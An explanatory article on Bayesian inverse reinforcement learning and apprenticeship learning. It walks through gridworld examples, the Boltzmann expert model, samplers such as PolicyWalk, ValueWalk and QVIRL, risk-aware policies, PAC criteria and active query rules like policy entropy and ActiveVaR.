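# Bayesian active inverse reinforcement learning and PAC guarantees for apprenticeship learning

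## What are inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from how it acts. The inferred goal is expressed as a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number for how desirable it is. Apprenticeship learning uses the inferred reward to produce a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that does well on the same task. The observed agent is called the expert, and the system that infers the reward is called the learner. Researchers have used these methods to teach a helicopter advanced manoeuvres from a pilot's flights, predict taxi drivers' routes, and study the motives of mice in a maze.

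IRL also interests people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a beneficial machine should aim only to realise human preferences, should start out uncertain about them, and should learn about them from human behaviour. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) presents Bayesian IRL as one way to put that proposal into practice. In Bayesian IRL, the learner keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards.

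### Markov decision processes

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (also called the dynamics), a reward function, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action.

Bajgar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a gridworld of 36 cells. The agent can stay put or step in one of four directions, and with probability 0.1 a random action replaces the one it chose. The goal cell gives a reward of +100 and ends the episode. An ordinary cell gives a reward of -1 per step. Mud, water and lava cells have their own penalties, and one corner is a "jail" with a negative reward and no exit.

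A policy gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. An agent that follows it receives a sequence of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum, in which the first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, the value in these experiments, the goal's reward of 100 adds 81 to the return of an agent two steps away and 65.6 to that of an agent four steps away. A jail that gives a reward of −10 at every step forever has a return of −10/(1 − 0.9) = −100.

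From an ordinary cell on the bottom edge of the board, with the goal two cells to the right and a mud cell in between, the agent can cross the mud or walk around it over ordinary cells in four steps. If we ignore the random slips and write m for the mud's reward, crossing gives a return of −1 + 0.9m + 81 = 80 + 0.9m, and walking around gives 62.2. These returns are optimal Q-values, where Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The two routes tie when m is about −19.8, and crossing is better when m is higher. If m is −50, crossing has a Q-value of 35, which is 27.2 less than walking around. The immediate regret is this loss from a single choice when all later choices are optimal. The regret of a whole policy is the expected return of the optimal policy minus its own.

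### From behaviour back to reward

In a gridworld this small, an agent that knows the reward can compute the best policy exactly. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes IRL as the inverse problem, which is to find the reward that best explains a set of demonstrations, given an MDP without its reward function. Each demonstration is a trajectory, the sequence of the expert's states and actions. In the gridworld, the learner knows the map, the slip rate, γ and the rewards of the goal and the ordinary cells, but not the rewards for mud, water and lava. If the expert walks around the mud, the mud reward m is probably below −19.8. The detour doesn't show whether m is −30 or −90, because the expert would take the same path in either case. This kind of ambiguity is general, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and therefore fits any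 behaviour.

Behavioural cloning copies the expert's actions instead of inferring a reward. It fits a mapping from states to actions by supervised learning and needs no model of the dynamics. It is weakest in states that the expert never visited. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a crude version on gridworlds of 128 by 128 cells, in which 30% of moves failed and only a few of 64 square regions carried any reward. This version repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen one and acted at random elsewhere. It needed far more trajectories than the IRL learner, which came close to the expert's performance after only a few. Two other imitation methods never reached the expert's level because they learned a single rule for each region, which was too coarse. The test favours IRL, since the learner could plan with the true dynamics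 and knew that the reward was constant within each region.

The stronger reason to want a reward is that it survives a change in the world. Suppose the floor of the gridworld becomes more slippery. A path along the edge of the lava may be the best route when one step in ten goes astray and a reckless one when four in ten do. A copied policy still follows the old path, whereas a learner with the reward can plan again. Arora and Doshi trace this argument to Russell. The evidence for it is mixed when the world stays the same. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, describe experiments by Piot, Geist and Pietquin in which estimating a complicated reward often added error, and direct imitation did better. IRL won clearly when the reward was simple or the dynamics changed. Later work by the same group found that IRL could also win with complicated rewards,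 given a good representation of the reward and the transitions. (Adams and colleagues use "apprenticeship learning" more broadly, for any method whose end product is a policy, including direct imitation.)

A designer may also want IRL because the reward is hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off factors such as following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. They wrote that they could both drive competently, but neither felt able to state with confidence how much weight each factor should get.

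### Origins of the problem

The inverse question came out of control theory. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and, in some simple cases, derived the criterion it optimises. A year later Rudolf Kalman asked when a given linear controller is optimal for some cost function, and his paper became the usual starting point for inverse optimal control. According to Adams and colleagues, the early control-theoretic algorithms were designed more for stability than for optimality and did not learn from an expert's demonstrations. After control theorists began using observed trajectories around 2012, inverse optimal control became hard to distinguish from IRL.

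*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem for machine learning: find the reward an agent is optimising, given its behaviour over time in varied circumstances, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Russell offered no algorithm, but *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three. Two require the expert's complete policy, and the third works from a finite set of trajectories. Because many rewards fit the same policy, Ng and Russell added a heuristic for choosing the reward under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by the most.

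Abbeel and Ng then shifted the emphasis from the reward to the policy. They treated the reward as a weighted sum of known features and showed that a learner can come close to the expert's performance without recovering the expert's weights. In a driving simulator, one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including a "nasty" style that hit as many cars as possible, and the learned policies reproduced each style. Nobody had written down a true reward for these styles, so they judged the match by inspection and by comparing statistics such as the collision rate. The experiment also shows that the learned policy serves the expert's goal, whether that goal is good or bad.

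Two later papers used probability. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), combined prior knowledge with the expert's actions to obtain a probability distribution over rewards. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, proposed a probabilistic model of the expert's decisions to handle records of real driving, which are noisy and imperfect.

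### An expert who makes mistakes

If the learner assumes a perfect expert, a single slip is enough to rule out the true reward. The common remedy is the Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses better actions more often but sometimes errs. In state s this expert takes action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s,b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The rationality coefficient β sets how closely the expert follows the optimal action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows without limit the expert becomes optimal. Bajgar and colleagues assume, like most of the work they build on, that the learner knows β.

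The expert's choice probabilities depend only on differences between Q-values. If one action is better than another by 1 point, the expert is exp(β) times as likely to choose it. The table gives the resulting probabilities when the better action has one alternative and when it has four, each 1 point worse, as could happen with the gridworld's five actions.

| β | Odds over each rival | Probability of the better action, one rival | Probability of the better action, four rivals |
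|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 65% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 93% |

The coefficient β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on behaviour as multiplying β by ten. In the mud example with m = −50, the gap between the routes is 27.2 points, and an expert with β = 4 would practically never cross. With m = −20, the gap is under a fifth of a point, and the same expert would cross about a third of the time. The frequency of mistakes therefore indicates roughly how much worse the worse action is, which a perfect expert's behaviour would not reveal. In the jail, all five actions have the same Q-value, so the expert picks each at random with probability one fifth, whatever the value of β.

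### Learning the reward and training the apprentice

A biologist who studies mice wants to learn the reward itself, while an engineer who builds a self-driving car wants a policy that drives well. Ramachandran and Amir treated these as separate tasks. The difference matters more when the learner can choose which demonstrations to ask for, because a demonstration that helps with one task may be useless for the other.

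Once the expert has walked around the mud, the apprentice can choose the better action in that cell. As far as it can tell, m could still be anywhere from about −20 down to −100, but the better action is the same throughout that range. Someone who wants to learn the reward itself still has to narrow that wide range. The apprentice can even outperform the expert, because it can take the better action every time, while a Boltzmann-rational expert sometimes takes the worse one.

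Conversely, a small error in the reward can reverse the action. A learner that estimates m as −19 when it is actually −21 will cross the mud when it should not, though it loses only 1.1 points. Arora and Doshi conclude that neither the distance between two reward functions nor the number of states in which two policies disagree is a good measure of success. A single wrong step can matter a great deal, for instance if it leads into the jail. They recommend comparing the values of the two policies under the true reward, as regret does.

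The engineer may still need to know the reward later. Suppose a wall blocks the four-step detour, and the next shortest detour takes six steps and has a return of 48.5. The two routes now tie at m = −35, so knowing that m is below −19.8 no longer determines which is better.

Both aims call for a measure of uncertainty, and the standard one is entropy. The entropy of an unknown quantity is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to determine it. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits, and a certainty has an entropy of zero. The mutual information between two quantities is how much learning one reduces the entropy of the other, on average. When the quantity learned is the answer to a question the learner has not yet asked, the mutual information is also the expected information gain (EIG) of asking it.

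Suppose the learner initially treats every value of m between −100 and 0 as equally likely, as in the gridworld experiment. The expert will then cross the mud with a probability of about 0.2, and seeing which way the expert goes gives the learner roughly 0.7 bits of information about m when β is 4. An action in the jail is harder to predict, with an entropy of 2.3 bits, but it gives no information about m or any other reward.

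A policy with a high expected return can still have a serious chance of doing badly, so the apprentice may need to meet a stricter standard, "probably approximately correct" (PAC), a term from computational learning theory. An (ε, δ)-PAC policy has a regret below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, so ε is the tolerable loss and δ is the tolerable chance of exceeding it. Bajgar and colleagues take this probability over the rewards that the learner still considers possible, while Abbeel and Ng take it over the random sample of demonstrations. In the mud example, before any demonstration, walking around is the best policy on average for an agent that starts beside the mud. It loses 5 points or more only if m is above about −14.3, which has a probability of 14%. The policy therefore meets the standard for ε = 5 and δ = 0.15, but not for δ = 0.1. One demonstration in which an expert with β = 4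 walks around the mud cuts that 14% to almost zero, and the policy then meets the standard for δ = 0.1 too, even though m could still lie anywhere in a range of 80 points.

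## How do demonstrations become a probability distribution over rewards?

Bayesian IRL starts from a prior, a probability distribution p(r) over reward functions that describes the learner's beliefs before it sees the expert act. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the demonstrations D to give the posterior:

p(r | D) = p(D | r) p(r) / p(D).

The term p(D | r) is the likelihood, the probability that the expert would act as it did if r were the true reward. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, it is a product with one factor for each observed action:

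p(D | r) = Π exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s,b)).

The product is over the observed state-action pairs, and Q* is the optimal Q-value under r. To justify multiplying the factors, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert pursues the reward instead of exploring and follows one fixed policy regardless of what happened earlier.

The full probability of a trajectory also includes the probability of each next state. These transition probabilities do not depend on the reward, so they multiply the likelihood of every candidate reward by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by p(D). If the expert steps towards the goal and slips into the lava, the slip is not evidence that the expert likes lava. The dynamics still affect the likelihood through Q*. A learner that also has to infer the dynamics from the trajectories must include the transition probabilities in the likelihood.

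### A two-action example

Suppose there is one state with two actions, and the episode ends after either of them, so the Q-value of each action is simply its reward. Action 1 is either better or worse than action 2 by 1 point. The learner gives each possibility a probability of 50%, and β = 2. The expert takes the better action with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.881 and the worse one with probability 0.119. If the expert takes action 1, the probability that action 1 is better becomes

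0.881 × 0.5 / (0.881 × 0.5 + 0.119 × 0.5) = 0.881.

A second observation of action 1 raises the probability to 0.982. The pattern is easier to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Each observation of action 1 multiplies the odds by 0.881/0.119, or e², which adds 2 to the log-odds. Each observation of action 2 subtracts 2, so the probability returns to 50% if the expert takes each action once.

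The posterior also depends on the prior. A learner that initially gave action 1 a 10% chance of being better would reach 45% after seeing it chosen once and 86% after seeing it chosen twice. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known about the rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior, both peaked at zero, when most states probably have negligible rewards. For tasks with a few valuable goals, they suggest a Beta prior that puts more probability near the two ends of the range. For adventure games, in which an agent searches a dungeon for treasure, they used a prior that correlates the rewards of neighbouring states.

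The likelihood can change too. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposed a method for an optimal expert whose whole policy is known. Ramachandran and Amir show that this method returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies the Bayesian approach to language models, using choices between pairs of outputs instead of actions. Its likelihood, the Bradley–Terry model, has the same form as the two-action example.

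A single reward behind all the demonstrations is also an assumption. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, pooled demonstrations from experts with different rewards and inferred both the rewards and how many there were. With two kinds of expert, their sampler sorted all 20 demonstrations correctly. With three, it found the right number of kinds but sorted the demonstrations much less accurately, because two of the kinds behaved too similarly.

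### Why inference is expensive

The two-action example has only two candidate rewards, and its Q-values can be read off directly. A gridworld of 36 cells with ten possible rewards per cell has 10³⁶ candidates, and p(D) is a sum over all of them. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids this sum by taking a random walk through the candidates, with steps chosen so that the time spent in each region is proportional to the region's posterior probability. Each step requires only the ratio of two candidates' posterior probabilities, in which p(D) cancels. The candidates the walk visits serve as samples from the posterior.

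Each step still requires the likelihood of a new candidate reward, which depends on Q*. To compute Q* from a reward, the learner has to solve a full planning problem, finding the best behaviour in every state. In Katupilla and Lakshminath's sampler, each planning run makes 100 passes of value updates over a 100-cell grid. For larger tasks, planning means training a neural network. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one such training run can take hours and that a sampler would need thousands of them in sequence.

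Ramachandran and Amir's own sampler, PolicyWalk, reduces the cost by reusing the previous plan. It moves over a grid of reward vectors as follows:

1. Start from a random reward vector and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward vector, chosen at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed reward. This is cheap, because the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards.
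4. Check whether any action now beats the policy's own choice. If one does, find the new optimal policy, starting from the old one. A few rounds of improvement are usually enough.
5. Accept the proposal if it is more probable than the current reward. If it is less probable, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. Then return to step 2.

In tests on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, this method's rewards and policies were closer to the truth than those from Ng and Russell's older algorithm. Both experts were imperfect in ways the Boltzmann model does not describe exactly. One was a reinforcement learner stopped before it converged, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

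Ramachandran and Amir also prove that, under a uniform prior, the number of steps PolicyWalk needs grows only with the square of the number of states. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink as the number of states grows. They regard this as harmless because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards. But with β fixed, smaller rewards mean a more random expert, so the proof covers only cases in which each action carries less information about the reward as the MDP grows.

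### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

It is much easier to go from Q-values to rewards. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a sampler called ValueWalk on this fact. It uses the inverse Bellman equation,

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γE[max Q*(s',a')],

where the expectation is over the next state s' and the maximum is over the actions a' available there. In the mud gridworld, suppose a candidate gives a Q-value of 60 to stepping from the mud onto the goal, which is worth 100. If we ignore slips, the mud's reward must be 60 − 0.9 × 100 = −30. No planning is necessary, because the candidate Q-values already determine the best action in every state.

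At each step, ValueWalk proposes a complete set of Q-values and derives the rewards from it. It evaluates the prior at those rewards and the likelihood at the Q-values. It then multiplies the two, along with a correction factor for the change of variables from rewards to Q-values, to get the posterior probability up to a constant. Finally, it accepts or rejects the Q-values and rewards together. Bajgar and colleagues prove that the accepted rewards are valid samples from the reward posterior.

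The calculation is also smooth enough to have a usable gradient, which points toward higher posterior probability. ValueWalk therefore uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that follows the gradient to make long jumps that are still likely to be accepted. PolicyWalk's random steps are either short, so that successive samples are almost identical, or long and usually rejected. The table gives the computing time in seconds per effective sample, which is equivalent to one independent draw. The middle row is for a version of PolicyWalk that also uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

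| Sampler | Gridworld with 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, much of the speedup comes from gradients alone, but avoiding the planning step makes sampling another 24 times faster. On the 9-state gridworld, the posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk did not differ significantly in statistical tests.

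That small gridworld also shows how a posterior can represent ambiguity. The expert always headed for the final cell, whose true reward was +10. Under the posterior, this reward could also be mildly negative, but only if rewards elsewhere were negative too, since an expert may also hurry to the exit to escape bad states. A single best estimate would not show this possibility. More demonstrations narrow such a posterior, though not always to a single reward.

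ValueWalk can also handle continuous states by replacing the table of Q-values with a neural network. On three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft, it approached the expert's performance with fewer demonstrations than the other methods tested. However, training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL.

### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling

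AVRIL uses variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. It adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, until the distribution is as close as possible to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

Chan and van der Schaar avoid solving thousands of planning problems by training two neural networks together in a single run. One network gives a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, and the other gives a Q-value for each action. The training objective favours Q-values that make the expert's actions likely and a reward distribution close to the prior. To keep the two networks consistent, it also favours Q-values whose implied rewards are probable under the reward distribution. A coefficient λ sets the weight of this third term.

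Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge a limitation of the shortcut. Each reward function has its own optimal Q-values, so one set of Q-values cannot represent a whole distribution of rewards. In the two-action example, after one observation of action 1, the learner should still assign action 2 a 12% chance of being better. A single Q estimate gives only one gap between the actions' values, and the link between Q-values and rewards then shifts the reward distribution towards that gap.

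AVRIL was tested on intensive care records, where it had to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator and, in a harder version, whether they would also give antibiotics. It had the highest accuracy of the methods compared. The inferred reward for ventilation also rose as the patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. But nobody knows the doctors' true reward, and accuracy in predicting actions does not show whether the uncertainty about the reward is right.

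When Bajgar and colleagues compared AVRIL with ValueWalk on the 9-state gridworld, AVRIL's distributions for some rewards were much too narrow, making the true rewards of the goal and an obstacle extremely improbable. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) found in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the result depended heavily on λ. In a similar gridworld, with λ = 0.2, the standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where it should have been between 40 and 64. Raising λ to 0.5 reduced the standard deviation to almost zero in eight states, and lowering λ to 0.1 left the distribution close to the prior.

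An alternative, QVIRL, keeps the speed of variational inference but fits a distribution over Q-values. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers for calculating correlations with other Q-values. Together these define a joint Gaussian distribution. The correlations matter because the expert's behaviour reveals only differences between Q-values, so the learner may be very unsure of two Q-values and still know their difference quite precisely.

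To obtain the reward distribution, QVIRL applies the inverse Bellman equation to these uncertain Q-values. The equation includes a maximum over the next actions, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL therefore approximates it with a method that Charles Clark published in 1961. The mean and variance of the maximum of two Gaussians have exact formulas, so Clark's method replaces that maximum with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, then does the same for the maximum of this Gaussian and the third variable, and so on. For two independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the result has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83. The mean is above zero because the agent can take whichever action turns out better. With this approximation, the reward is a weighted sum of Gaussians, so it is also Gaussian.

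The likelihood needs a second approximation because the Boltzmann formula must be averaged over the uncertain Q-values. QVIRL shrinks the difference between two actions' Q-values, and shrinks it more when the difference is more uncertain. If action 1 is better by exactly 1 point and β = 2, the expert takes it with probability 0.88. If the difference instead has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the approximation gives a probability of 0.79.

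Training then maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions minus the KL divergence between the reward distribution and the prior. In small gridworlds these two terms need no weight like AVRIL's λ, but in continuous environments the designer again has to choose one. The objective differs slightly from the standard variational one because it takes the logarithm of an averaged probability instead of averaging the logarithm. QVIRL is therefore not guaranteed to find the Gaussian closest to the true posterior, and its accuracy has to be checked by experiment.

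Another way to obtain the posterior is to first infer a distribution over the agents' policies and then derive the rewards from it. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) does this in settings where agents may also care about one another's rewards.

### From a posterior to a policy

An apprentice has to act without knowing which reward is true. The simplest rule is to maximise the expected return, averaged over the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this requires solving only one planning problem. The return of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy visits each state, so its average return over the posterior equals its return under the average reward. The optimal policy for the average reward therefore has the highest average return, and it also minimises the expected regret.

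This rule ignores the spread of the posterior. Suppose the learner in the mud example believes m is equally likely to be anywhere between −30 and 0. At the average, −15, crossing returns 66.5 and the detour returns 62.2, so the apprentice crosses. But in the worst 10% of cases, m averages −28.5 and crossing returns only about 54.4.

That last figure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst cases, here the worst 10%. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine it with the mean. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

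λ × (mean return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR,

where λ now expresses the user's tolerance for risk and has nothing to do with AVRIL's λ. In the mud example, the apprentice crosses if λ is above roughly 0.65 and otherwise takes the detour. Brown and colleagues argue that a policy based only on the mean can be reckless, while one that prepares for the worst conceivable reward can be uselessly timid, like a car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

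They prefer CVaR to the simpler value at risk, which is the return at the edge of the worst 10%. Value at risk does not register how bad the cases beyond that edge are, and finding the policy that maximises it is computationally intractable in general. CVaR can be written as

CVaR = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) },

where X is the return and 1 − α is the share of worst cases, so α = 0.9 for the worst 10%. The expectation can be an average over posterior samples from a method such as PolicyWalk. If the learner describes a policy by its expected discounted number of visits to each state and action, the return under every sampled reward is linear in those numbers. The whole problem becomes a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. This requires a finite MDP with known dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends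 the approach to continuous states and unknown dynamics by improving the policy in small steps.

### How accurate are the fast methods?

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL and AVRIL on 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds, using ValueWalk's samples as the reference posterior. They gave each method five demonstrations of at most five steps from an expert with β = 2, so most of the 64 cells never appeared in the data. They helped AVRIL by giving it the known dynamics, which the original version does not use, and by picking the λ that brought it closest to the reference on ten separate gridworlds.

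The first row shows how often a cell's true reward lay inside the method's 90% credible interval, the range that holds 90% of its posterior probability. The third row gives the average distance that probability in a method's reward distribution would have to move to match ValueWalk's distribution. The fourth row shows how much the method's predicted action probabilities differ from ValueWalk's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100.

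| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Disagreement with ValueWalk's action predictions | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| True return, policy for the mean | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| True return, policy for the worst 10% | 75.8 | 66.9 | 36.7 |

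AVRIL's intervals missed nearly half of the true rewards, and the policy based on its mean reward did worse than acting at random. QVIRL's intervals had almost exactly the right coverage, but coverage alone is a weak test. The learner's prior matched the distribution that generated the rewards, so a learner that ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also have covered about 90% of the true rewards. The distance from ValueWalk's posterior and the returns are better evidence that QVIRL had learned something close to the right distribution. QVIRL's action predictions were only slightly closer to ValueWalk's than AVRIL's were. The learners knew the correct β, so these tests measure how well each method computes the posterior, not how well the model fits a real person.

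QVIRL was less reliable in the tails of the distribution, which matter most for a cautious apprentice. When the experimenters evaluated the policies under ValueWalk's posterior, optimising QVIRL's CVaR instead of its mean reduced the average return from 106.4 to 89.6. The average over the worst 10% of cases rose only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error. In a simpler example with one unknown cell, QVIRL's uncertainty did make the apprentice sensibly cautious. The apprentice could take a shortcut through the cell, worth 8.0 on average, or a safe detour worth 5.2. When it valued the unknown reward at two standard deviations below the mean, the shortcut's value fell to 2.7 and the apprentice took the detour.

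In two larger simulations, a lunar lander and a highway with other cars, QVIRL reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns a single set of Q-values. Most query rules for active IRL also need a measure of uncertainty about Q-values or policies, which QVIRL provides and AVRIL does not.

QVIRL is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. Bajgar and colleagues trained it on 20 demonstrations each of the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, using stacks of four greyscale frames as input. In Pong, where the maximum score is 21, QVIRL scored 19.7, against 20.0 for IQ-Learn, 19.1 for behavioural cloning and −5.2 for AVRIL. In Space Invaders it scored 701, against 740 for IQ-Learn, 658 for AVRIL and 597 for behavioural cloning. The differences between QVIRL and IQ-Learn are within the margin of error.

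QVIRL also gave much higher probabilities than the other methods to expert actions in demonstrations not used in training. Part of this advantage may come from its formula, which averages over uncertain Q-values and so makes extreme predictions less often. The Atari tests do not show whether its reward distribution is accurate, because no sampler can yet supply a reference posterior for a game played from pixels. The prior also required some knowledge of each game, because QVIRL's designers chose by hand how much weight to give features such as motion and screen layout. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders on one graphics processor.

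## How does a learner choose which demonstration to ask for?

Demonstrations take up an expert's time, and many of them add little. In the mud example, an expert with β = 4 who has walked around the mud once will almost certainly do so again, so a second demonstration from the same cell would barely change the posterior. Dangerous situations, in which reliable behaviour matters most, may also be rare in ordinary recordings. Bajgar and colleagues give both reasons for active IRL, in which the learner chooses what the expert demonstrates next. It repeats a loop:

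1. Compute the posterior over rewards from the prior and all the demonstrations so far, usually as a set of samples.
2. Score every possible query with an acquisition function. A query is usually a starting state.
3. Ask the expert to act from the state with the highest score, for one step or for a whole trajectory.
4. Add the answer to the demonstrations and return to step 1.

The loop ends when the query budget runs out or the remaining uncertainty falls below a chosen threshold. In Bajgar and colleagues' gridworlds, step 1 took between five seconds and about five minutes, while step 2 took almost no time because it reuses the posterior samples to compute the scores. Some learners, such as the one in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), choose the environment instead of the starting state.

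Ideally, a learner would ask the question whose answer will reduce regret the most. To find that question, it would have to consider every possible answer and, for each one, compute a new posterior, plan a new apprentice policy and evaluate that policy's regret. In 2011, Robert Cohn and colleagues proposed a similar rule, which scores a query by the expected gain in the policy's value. Melo and Lopes (2013) note in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this rule requires extensive computation, and they propose a form of binary search over candidate rewards instead. Most other rules also replace the ideal score with one that is easier to compute.

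### Policy entropy

*Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) introduced the first active method for IRL. The method measures uncertainty about the expert's policy, because uncertainty about the reward does not always affect behaviour. In a state with only one available action, for example, every reward leads to the same choice.

Each candidate reward implies a probability π(s,a) that the expert takes action a in state s, so the posterior over rewards also gives a distribution over this probability. Lopes and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal buckets and write μ(k) for the posterior probability that π(s,a) lies in bucket k. The score of a state is the entropy of this distribution, averaged over the |A| actions:

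H̄(s) = −(1/|A|) Σ_a Σ_k μ(k) log μ(k).

The score is zero if each action's probability falls in the same bucket under every candidate reward. It is high if the candidate rewards imply different expert behavior.

Lopes and colleagues illustrate the rule with an agent that moves left or right along 21 points between −1 and 1, where the reward peaks at 0.15. The initial demonstrations cover only the three points at each end, so the peak could be almost anywhere in between. The learner asks about the points 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 in turn. Each answer shows which side of the point the peak is on, and together they place it between 0.1 and 0.2. This is close to bisection, the standard way to locate a point by repeatedly halving an interval. The queries are effective because an answer at one point is also evidence about the others. Lopes and colleagues expect little benefit from active queries when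 the prior treats the rewards of different states as independent.

Bajgar and colleagues object that policy entropy can waste queries on states where the apprentice already knows what to do. Their counterexample has two states with two actions each, and β = 2. In the known state, action 1 is better by either 4 or 6 points, with equal probability. In the uncertain state, each action is worth 3 points with probability 0.9 and 2 points with probability 0.1, so either one could be better. The entropy of the exact action probabilities is 1.0 bits in the known state and 0.860 bits in the uncertain one. The rule would therefore select the known state, where no answer could improve the apprentice.

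Unlike this calculation, the practical version of the rule groups probabilities into buckets. In the known state, the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.9997 or 0.99999. With ten buckets, the number Bajgar and colleagues use in their experiments, both values fall into the top bucket, so the state scores zero. The uncertain state still scores 0.860, so the rule correctly chooses it.

The failure returns when the gaps between actions are smaller. If action 1 is better by either 0.2 or 0.8 points, the expert takes it with probability 0.60 or 0.83, respectively. These probabilities fall into different buckets, so the known state scores 1.0 again. The objection therefore holds for moderate gaps, but not for the large ones in the published example.

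### ActiveVaR

In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) criticise policy entropy for ignoring both the apprentice's policy and how serious its mistakes would be. They imagine a robot that sees a person put a vase in the centre of a table. The person may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup. The robot should ask about the situations in which a wrong guess would be most serious.

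Their rule, ActiveVaR, scores a state by the value at risk of the apprentice's regret from that state:

α(s) = VaR_δ(V*(s) − V^A(s) | D).

Here V*(s) is the expected return of the optimal policy from state s, and V^A(s) is that of the apprentice policy. With δ = 0.05, the value at risk is the 95th percentile of the regret.

The learner first computes the optimal policy for the most probable reward and uses it as the apprentice policy. It then calculates this policy's regret from every state under each sampled reward, finds the percentile of regret for each state, and asks for a demonstration from the state where that percentile is highest. Brown and colleagues stop the loop when the highest percentile falls below a tolerance ε. This threshold limits how much the apprentice is likely to lose from any starting state.

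In one gridworld, an agent starting anywhere on the right-hand side has to cross a blue cell. After one query there, the policy-entropy method picked another state next to a blue cell, while ActiveVaR picked a state next to a yellow one. If every route crosses a blue cell, the blue cell's reward cannot make one route better than another, so further queries about it would not help the apprentice.

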